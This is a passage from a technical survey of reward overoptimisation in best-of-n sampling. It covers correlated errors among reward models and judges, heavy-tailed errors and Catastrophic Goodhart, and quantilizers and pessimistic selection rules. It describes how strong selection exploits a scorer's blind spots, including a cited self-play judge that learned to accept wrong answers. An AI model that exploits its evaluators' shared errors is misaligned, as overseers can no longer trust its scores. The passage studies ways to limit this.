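A developer could try to reduce shared error by combining reward models that different companies trained on different data. Most of the evidence on whether such models make different mistakes comes from studies of language models that answer questions or act as judges.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. As reward models improve, they may therefore share a larger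 proportion of their remaining mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once. On RewardBench, which tests preferences between pairs of answers and is thus closer to reward modelling, the panel was worth 2.0 independent judges.

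Other measurements vary. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Afrin and Shihab estimate that panels of four evaluator models were worth about 1.5 independent evaluators. But they measured errors against another model's scores, so that model's own mistakes may have made the evaluators' errors look more correlated than they were.

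These correlations also may not apply directly to best-of-n, because Kohli and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured them across different questions, while best-of-n depends on how errors vary between answers to the same question. If hard questions cause all the reward models to overrate every candidate equally, the models' errors will be correlated across questions, but they won't change which answer is chosen.

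Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations to judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same one is

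p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Lowering ρ affects only the second term, so the total can still increase if the second model is less accurate. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, when ρ falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the rate at which both models accept a false claim falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing the second model with one that accepts 25% of false claims would raise the rate to 9.5%, even with the lower correlation.

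Selecting for diversity more carefully seems to help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose ensembles by their estimated diversity and compared them with other ensembles of similar ability. Majority votes of the more diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per 100, and the largest reduction on any benchmark was 4.3 per 100. When building an ensemble of reward models, it makes sense to look for accurate members first and then prefer those whose errors overlap least on answers of known quality.

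### Checking the winner with a fresh scorer

Rescoring the winning response with a reward model that wasn't used to select it counters the optimizer's curse only to the extent that the new model's errors are unrelated to the ensemble's.

Suppose five reward models with ρ = 0.8, σ = 1 and normal errors are used to choose among 1,000 equally good answers. The winner's mean score will be about 2.97 points too high. The shared part of the errors contributes 0.80 of the 0.84 variance in the mean's error, so it accounts for about 95% of the winner's error. A sixth reward model from the same training procedure would overrate the winner by 2.83 points on average, so its score would appear to confirm the choice. Even if the sixth model's errors had a correlation of only 0.4 with the others', it would overrate the winner by 1.41 points on average.

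Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a similar result for self-improvement loops, in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps those that a judge scores highly. They assume that a second judge has some fraction of the first judge's bias, plus unrelated errors that average zero. On average, the second judge then overstates the true improvement by that fraction of the increase in bias. If selection has raised the bias by 2 points and the fraction is one half, the second judge overstates the improvement by 1 point. New test questions do not remove this error if the judge scoring them has the same bias. A judge from another model family may still share some of the bias. They cite a self-play experiment in which a judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other families also accepted.

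New questions help when the error comes from the choice of questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrite that did best on a small set of questions with fixed scoring rules. In loops that used 16 questions, the reported improvement was typically off by 15.5 percentage points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, because an instruction that scored well by chance on the first 16 questions had no advantage from that luck on the next 64. But if one reward model overrates an answer for its length, the next will probably overrate it for the same reason.

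The problem can get worse if developers train the base model on the selected answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses loops in which a model learns from outputs that a verifier has accepted. The verifier removes the errors it can detect, and the model learns to imitate the rest. An ensemble removes more errors than a single verifier, but the errors that all its members miss still enter the training data.

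Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend checking how much bias a fresh scorer shares by comparing it with a reference whose errors arise differently, such as code execution, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers. These references are often too slow or expensive to use on every candidate, but a developer can apply them to a sample of winners. If the ensemble's scores for those winners are much too high even where its members agree, the remaining error is mostly shared, and neither adding members of the same kind nor increasing λ is likely to remove it.

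## How heavy-tailed errors change what more sampling buys

A developer can use the computation to sample more candidates instead of adding reward models. Whether more candidates help depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors and on which answers it makes them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring of many candidates can be no better than a random answer.

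### Two error distributions compared

In the first section's example, true reward and error were independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's expected true reward rose with every added candidate. This example keeps the same true rewards, but the error now exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. These errors average 2 instead of 0, which does not affect the ranking. The table gives the winner's expected true reward, where 0 is the base model's average.

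| Candidates | Normal errors | Errors with a 1/t² tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the selected answer's true reward peaks at about 0.75 with seven or eight candidates and then falls towards 0. About one error in 1,000 exceeds 32, while the highest of 1,000 true rewards is about 3.2, so the selected answer is usually the one with the largest error.

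The LCB rule changes neither column, because all the answers have the same width. True reward cannot peak in the normal example, even if true reward and error are correlated, as long as they are jointly normal. The expected true reward is then a linear function of the score, so it moves in one direction as n grows.

### What an extreme score reveals

Suppose half the answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. An answer that scores s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is correct are the density of the error distribution at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives the resulting probability that the answer is correct for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution in the second row has an exponential tail with a scale of 1.

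| Error distribution | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1/t² tail | 77% | 58% | 53% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true rewards and independent errors. As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n approaches its highest possible value if the errors are normal, plateaus if they are Laplace, and falls back to the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed. A higher correlation between score and true reward moves the peak in true reward to a larger n but does not remove it.

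The eventual fall in true reward can be too slow to observe. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distributions, whose tails become lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward had clearly fallen by n = 512. With 30, it was still rising, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A fault confined to the top 0.01% of scores can lower the average true reward by at most 0.6% of the reward range at n = 64, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000. A test at one value of n therefore cannot show that a larger n is safe.

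### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how the tail of the error affects true reward when true rewards have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Let V be the true reward, X the error and V + X the score. The error is heavy-tailed if

e^(ct) × P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every c > 0

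They study what happens to the average true reward of answers that score at least t as t rises. This is close to best-of-n, whose winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of scores. Their theorem for heavy tails has three conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as one error does, because a large sum almost always comes from a single large error.
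- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter: for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

The average true reward of the high-scoring answers then returns to the base model's average. In the example with the 1/t² tail, an answer with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to score 100 or more, and one with a true reward of 2 needs an error of at least 98. The second is only 4% more likely, so selecting for high scores barely favours better answers. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 5, the same two-point advantage makes an answer about 4,700 times as likely to pass.

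A companion theorem covers errors X for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors. For such errors, the average true reward grows without limit if V and X are independent and V has no upper limit. Neither theorem covers exponential tails, because this ratio stays constant for them.

The paper's best-known result is that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some other model has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as small as one likes. The proof constructs a model that behaves like the base model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. With the 1/t² tail, one in 100 million answers scores above 10,000. A model that gave such answers 0.1% of the time would raise the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. Its true reward can hardly improve, because 99.9% of its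 answers are as before. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average score by no more than about 0.14.

This result matters mainly for reinforcement learning, where developers use a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. Best-of-n would need about 100 million draws to find one such answer. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training might not lead to one.

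### When the error depends on the true reward

Both theorems about high scores require independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet answers that score exactly 2 have an average true reward of 0.88, and those that score 4 average only 0.29. As the threshold rises, the average eventually climbs towards 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among answers with V between −1 and 1, a better one needs a smaller error to reach the same score. Their point still stands, since the average never grows without limit.

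They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Gui and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors that were larger for worse answers, and best-of-n did worse than random selection. One of the scorers that failed in this way still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Answers whose errors differ in size are the ones for which the LCB rule is designed. Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly when wrong answers overtake correct ones, if both have normally distributed scores and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation:

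n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With a difference of 1 in the means and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the LCB rule uses these standard deviations as widths, setting λ = 1 widens the difference in means to 1.3 and raises n* to about 12,000. Setting λ = 2 raises n* to about 1.5 million. A fixed penalty therefore delays the decline by a large factor but does not prevent it.

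The standard deviation can also fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward but a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true reward falls without limit. An LCB rule that used the exact standard deviations would assign the same penalty to every option, so it would not change which one is selected.

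Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence. If true reward and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true reward above a high score m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This factor is always positive if the true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, a strongly negative covariance can make the factor negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selection makes the answers worse from the second candidate onwards.

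In their other case, the true reward has an exponential distribution, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mostly on bad answers. The expected true reward then falls to its minimum of 0 as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the tail falls as 1/t², a tenfold higher score divides the expected true reward by 100, and if it falls as 1/t³, by 1,000. This difference disappears for best-of-n because a lighter tail also produces lower winning scores. Once errors dominate the ranking, the winner's expected true reward is about 2/n with either tail, compared with an average of 1 for the base model. It then depends more on which answers get the large errors than on how large the errors are.

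### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher, whereas the theorem describes a large gain at a small KL divergence.

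More recent evidence is consistent with this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The highest scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution did not.

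These studies measured scores, not errors. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, because an extreme error normally produces an extreme score. But the scores do not show whether the large errors fall on bad answers. If they do, even light-tailed errors can cause overoptimisation.

Tails are also easy to misjudge. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested estimates of the tail index, which is 0 for a normal or exponential tail and 0.5 for a 1/t² tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, two versions of a language model seemed to differ by 0.28 in the tail index of their toxicity scores. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold in each group, or about 31,400 answers per group if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

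An estimated tail index has a standard error of about (1 + index)/√m, where m is the number of values above the threshold. For the top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 texts, the standard error would be about 0.035. That is small enough to rule out a 1/t² tail, but too large to distinguish a normal tail from that of a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, whose index is 0.03.

### What happens to widths and penalty weights

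If errors have a 1/t² tail, their variance is infinite, so the rule can't use their standard deviation as the width. Even a finite standard deviation is a poor guide to the size of extreme errors. The table shows how many standard deviations the rule must subtract for all the lower bounds to hold at once 95% of the time. It compares normal errors with errors from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation.

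| Candidates | Normal errors | t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 16 |

For a single answer, the heavy-tailed errors look slightly safer than the normally distributed ones. A penalty weight that gives valid bounds at n = 64 would be far too small at n = 1,000.

The penalty helps more if heavy tails arise because a few answers are much harder to score than the rest. Suppose 1,000 candidates have normal errors, with a standard deviation of 20 for ten of them and 1 for the others. Without a penalty, one of the ten is selected more than 99% of the time. If the widths equal the true standard deviations, this falls to about 15% with λ = 2 and 1% with λ = 3. The errors look heavy-tailed only when all the answers are pooled, and correct widths let the rule penalize the harder-to-score answers more.

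An ensemble's disagreement can provide such widths if few members make the same large error. Suppose a share q of the members overrate an answer by x, and the scores are otherwise equal. The mean rises by qx and the standard deviation by x√(q(1 − q)), so the mistake lowers the penalised score only if

λ > √( q / (1 − q) )

With five members, λ must exceed 0.5 if one member makes the mistake, 0.82 if two do, 1.22 if three do and 2 if four do.

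### Medians and bounded scores

Bandit theorists have estimators that tolerate heavy-tailed payouts. A truncated mean discards or caps extreme payouts before averaging. Median-of-means splits an arm's payouts into groups, averages each group and takes the median, so a few extreme payouts can spoil only a few groups. Suppose a gambler has 1,000 payouts from an arm, knows only that their variance is 1, and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the confidence interval fails. Chebyshev's inequality gives the ordinary mean an interval width of about 32, while the standard bound for median-of-means gives about 0.67.

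These estimators need many independent rewards from the same arm, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. The nearest substitute is the median score of an ensemble. Suppose five members have independent errors with the 1/t² tail. For a single member, one answer in 1,000 has an error above 32. That threshold falls to about 16 for the mean of all five and to 4.6 for their median, since a large error in the median requires large errors from three members at once. But the median keeps any error the members share, and if only one member correctly gives a flawed answer a low score, that score has little effect.

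Bounding a single reward model's scores may have no effect on best-of-n, which uses only their ranking. For example, an increasing function that maps every score into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the winner unchanged. With an ensemble, bounding each member's score before averaging can change the winner, because it limits how far one member can raise the mean.

A hard cap on scores also changes the result because it creates ties. In the example with the 1/t² tail, the average score is 2. With a cap at 3 and 1,000 candidates, about 170 tie for the top score. Choosing among them at random gives an expected true reward of 0.84, compared with 0.08 for ordinary best-of-n and 0.75 at the best possible n. With normal errors, however, choosing at random from the same top 17% would reduce the true reward from 2.29 to 1.05, so a developer who caps the scores needs to know that the errors are heavy-tailed.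 Kwa and colleagues add that capping is harmful when extreme outcomes really matter, as with share-trading profits.

### Adapting to the scores of each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose deciding separately for each prompt how much to trust high scores. Their method does not subtract a width. It chooses an answer at random, with probabilities that favour higher scores, and adjusts how strongly it favours them:

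1. Draw n answers and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K about √n, and compute each one's gap to 1.
3. Calculate κ, the average of log(G / gap), where G is the gap of the next-highest score. This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard estimator of tail shape.
4. Set α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant.
5. Choose an answer with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1) × score / τ)^(1/(α − 1)), where τ controls how selective the rule is.

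As α approaches 1, the weight in the last step becomes exp(score / τ). At α = 2, it is 1 + score / τ. With τ = 0.1, the exponential weight makes an answer that scores 0.9 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5, while the linear weight makes it 1.7 times as likely.

The formula for the weights comes from maximising the average score minus τ times the Tsallis divergence from the base model. For a new model π and a base model π₀, this divergence is

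( Σ π(y)^α × π₀(y)^(1 − α) − 1 ) / (α − 1)

where the sum covers all possible answers y. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested *Best-of-Tails* on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates, and on open-ended instructions with a fourth base model. Best-of-n and the exponential rule often overoptimised, so their accuracy fell as more candidates were added, while a fixed linear rule stopped improving early. In many settings, *Best-of-Tails* reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without the later decline. It beat all the alternatives in some settings but only matched best-of-n or the linear rule in others.

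These results do not show that the method detects heavy-tailed errors. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. Hsu and colleagues use the term for prompts on which many answers score close to the maximum, which may just mean that the question is easy. The method also treats a group of good answers and a suspicious outlier almost alike. If the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, κ is 1.46. If they are 0.99, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58, κ is 1.29.

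The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of about κ/√K, or 35% of κ at n = 64. Rescaling the scores with a different increasing function would change κ but not the ranking. In most of the experiments, Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts. This gives α = 1.5 at the median prompt, so the method cannot become more cautious overall when the reward model is worse.

Gui and colleagues' results also suggest that scores alone provide little information about the errors. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, they tested how well different measures predicted where limiting n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread of the highest scores had a predictive accuracy of 0.36. The figure was 0.98 for the correctness of the highest-scoring answers and 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy, but both measures require answers of known quality.

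## Limiting how far selection moves from ordinary answers

If a developer can't tell from the scores or their spread where the large errors are, they can still limit the damage by capping how strongly selection favours any answer. In best-of-n, n already sets such a cap, which gives a guarantee that holds whatever pattern the errors follow.

### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. If the base model gives the answer with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n × p. Best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than n times as likely as under the base model.

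Let ε² be the mean squared reward error over the base model's ordinary answers. No answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the winners is at most n times as large. The average size of an error never exceeds the root of its mean square, which gives

winner's expected error ≤ √(n × ε²)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for n = 4 but 1 for n = 100, which is no guarantee. The limit holds even if errors depend on one another or on the true reward, so it also covers errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

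*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n from the base model by (n−1)²/(2n−1). This implies a tighter limit on the winner's expected error, nε/√(2n−1). With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.15 for n = 4 and 0.71 for n = 100.

Some reward models come close to these limits. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, and the reward model overrates 1% of them by 1 and scores the rest correctly, so that ε = 0.1. At n = 100, the selected answer is an overrated one 63% of the time, so the expected error is 0.63. If the model instead overrates a quarter of the answers by 0.2, ε is still 0.1, and the expected error at n = 4 is 0.14.

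With less harmful errors, the limit is far too cautious. In the first section's example with normal errors, ε was 1 and the reward model overrated the winner of 1,000 by about 2.3, while even the tighter formula gives a limit of 22. With the 1/t² tail, ε² is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

### Drawing from a top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a rule that sets the limit independently of the number of draws. It ranks the possible actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is in some base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of acting on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds even if the costs are unknown,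 as long as they are never negative. Among all rules with the same guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated value.

To apply this to a language model, a developer could draw 1,000 answers and return a random one of the 100 with the highest scores. Drawing 10,000 and choosing among the top 1,000 would estimate the cut-off score more precisely, but still no answer would become more than about 10 times as likely as under ordinary sampling.

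Best-of-10 has the same limit of 10 as the 0.1-quantilizer but reaches lower scores. Its winner ranks at the 91st percentile of the base model's answers on average, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer, and falls outside the top tenth 35% of the time. However, the 0.1-quantilizer has a higher limit on its expected error. For ε = 0.1, its limit is 0.32, compared with 0.23 for best-of-10. A 0.19-quantilizer has the same error limit as best-of-10, and its answers rank at the 90.5th percentile on average. A quantilizer is therefore no better than best-of-n with a suitable n, but it has the advantage that drawing extra answers does no harm.

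The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and it weakens when a quantilizer makes several choices in sequence. If a 0.1-quantilizer chose each of five steps in an answer, it could make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly.

### Coverage and the two roles of n

A developer wants selection to improve answers as well as limit error, and always returning the first draw would keep errors small without improving anything. Huang and colleagues therefore measure regret, as in the bandit problem. Regret here is the average true reward under a better policy minus the average true reward of the returned answers, where a policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to the prompt.

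How small the regret can be depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues express as a number:

C = average of (probability under the better policy / probability under the base model)

The average is over answers drawn from the better policy, and a high C means poor coverage. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, which the base model gives 2% of the time, C is 50. If the base model is right 20% of the time and the better policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, C is 5.

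They prove that no selection rule that relies on draws, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √(C × ε²), for C of at least 16. For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that once n is large enough relative to C, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term, the loss from not finding answers as good as the better policy's, shrinks as n grows. The second, the limit on the winner's error given above, increases with n. If we leave out the constant and the logarithm and set C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the sum is smallest at n = 400, where it is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. At n = 40,000 it is 0.2.

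No choice of n avoids this conflict. Huang and colleagues constructed problems with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3) for every n. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01, ten times ε. In these problems, the better policy uses increasingly rare answers, whose true reward keeps rising while their scores fall. A small n misses these answers, but a large n gives the reward model's mistakes too much influence. The conflict arises because n sets both how widely the rule searches and how far it can move from the base model, which require different values of n.

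Best-of-n does better when the largest ratio between the two probabilities is small, not just the average ratio. If the largest ratio is C∞, setting n to about C∞ × log(1/ε) gives a regret of at most about √(C∞ × ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. For a question with a single correct final answer, C and C∞ are equal, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. In other cases, C∞ can be much larger than C. For example, if a policy makes 99.9% of its answers twice as likely as the base model does, and the other 0.1% a thousand times as likely, C is about 3 and C∞ is 1,000.

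### InferenceTimePessimism

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose has a separate parameter, β, for caution. It aims for the policy that maximises

average score − β × D

where D is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base model's answers, and the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. This is their version of the chi-squared divergence. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight:

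weight = (score − λ) / β if the score is above λ, and 0 otherwise

The number λ is not a penalty weight here. It is a cut-off that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights of these answers average 1. Sorting the scores and going through them once is enough.
3. Set M = (highest possible score − λ) / β, which is the largest weight any answer could have.
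4. Draw answers one at a time and accept each with probability weight / M. Return the first one accepted.
5. If n draws pass without an acceptance, return one more random draw.

Steps 4 and 5 are rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the answers from step 1 and returned the best-of-n winner if they accepted none.

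The table shows how β affects the choice among four answers. The percentages are each answer's share of the total weight.

| Score | β = 0.025 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 62.5% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Cut-off λ | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

With scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, however large n is. For β = 0.1, the limit is 11. A KL penalty of the same strength would give weights proportional to exp(score / β), which could make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. Rejection sampling needs M draws on average before it accepts one, so the smaller limit also makes the algorithm practical to run.

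### How the penalty replaces a width

The chi-squared penalty does for a whole policy what the width does for a single arm in the bandit problem. Let C now be the coverage number of any policy under consideration, which equals 1 + 2D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average true reward ≥ average score − ε × √C

so ε√C is the policy's width. For any positive β, this width is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β). Replacing C by 1 + 2D gives

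average true reward ≥ average score − β × D − β/2 − ε²/(2β)

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so maximising the average score minus β × D selects the policy with the highest lower bound on its true reward, which is the LCB rule. Each step of the bandit proof then applies. With β = ε/√C, where C is calculated for the better policy, the regret is at most 2ε√C, or twice that policy's width. For C = 4 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.004, compared with 0.03 for best-of-n. The algorithm only approximates the ideal policy, but Huang and colleagues prove that its regret has the same form, up to a constant, once n exceeds roughly √C/ε. In this example, that is about 2,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms.

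A policy that always returns one answer with base probability p has C = 1/p and a width of ε/√p. An arm that accounts for a share p of a bandit's record also has a width proportional to 1/√p, so the base model's probability corresponds to the pull count. For a long text, p is so small that no rule could give a useful lower bound for any single answer. But a random choice from the top tenth has C = 10 and a width of only 3.2ε, which is why the algorithm spreads its choice over many answers.

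The width doesn't show which answers the reward model has overrated. Two answers with the same score get the same weight, even if one is a clear explanation and the other is padded. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models could in principle separate them, but the models may share the same errors.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions. They drew about 20,000 answers to each question and ran both methods on repeated random subsets of these answers. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model, Mistral-7B, at n = 8,192, with the reward models ordered by size from 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

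| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made the answers worse than the base model's, and adding pessimism made them better than the base model's. With ArmoRM, best-of-n improved the answers, but pessimism reduced the improvement. This reduction is well outside the margin of error on GSM8K but not on MATH. For one GSM8K question that the researchers examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so best-of-n would select a correct answer given enough draws.

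The comparison favours pessimism in one respect, because it uses the best β for each setting but the same large n throughout. When Huang and colleagues also tuned n, best-of-n did about as well. They attribute this to the tasks, in which each answer was either right or wrong. C and C∞ were therefore equal, and by their theorem, best-of-n should then be nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference if graders also judge the reasoning, but a small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show one.

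The clearest benefit was that, for a fixed β, accuracy hardly fell as n grew, although avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually required some tuning of β. Once a developer has chosen β well, they can use as many draws as the budget allows.

### Judging by win rate instead

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether average true reward is the right goal. They point out that annotators usually only compare answers, so nobody observes the numerical reward. Doubling all the scores would change ε² but not which answer wins a comparison. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by δ, the probability that it misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better.

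Judged by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The problems where it fails under Huang and colleagues' standard involve rare answers that greatly affect the average reward, but a win rate counts each of those answers as only one win or loss.

An excessive n still does harm, so Sriraman and Block also propose drawing n answers and returning a random one of the top n/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Up to a constant factor, its regret in win rate is at most

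(share of the better policy lost to the limit) + M × δ + 1/n

The first term is the probability that the better policy would lose if no answer could be more than M times as likely as under the base model. For a fixed M, adding draws now only lowers the bound. InferenceTimePessimism can provably do worse than this rule on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β.

The bound describes how regret scales but gives little assurance in practice. If a reward model misjudges 10% of ordinary pairs, M × δ reaches 1 at M = 10, where the bound is uninformative because two win rates can never differ by more than 1. M also needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-n wherever they can tune n instead.

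### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / τ). A temperature τ near 0 gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random draw. For a fixed τ, the rule approaches the policy that a KL penalty of strength τ would produce as n grows.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows how quickly it does so. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the limiting policy makes the highest-scoring answers about 10 times as likely as the base model does. With 91 draws, the average score is at most 9% below that policy's, and further draws change little. If scores are spread less evenly, that factor can be far higher than 10, because exponential weights don't have a low maximum as the linear ones do.

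Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed the regret of this rule. Their bounds replace ε² with an average that gives large errors more influence as τ falls:

τ × log(average of exp(error² / τ))

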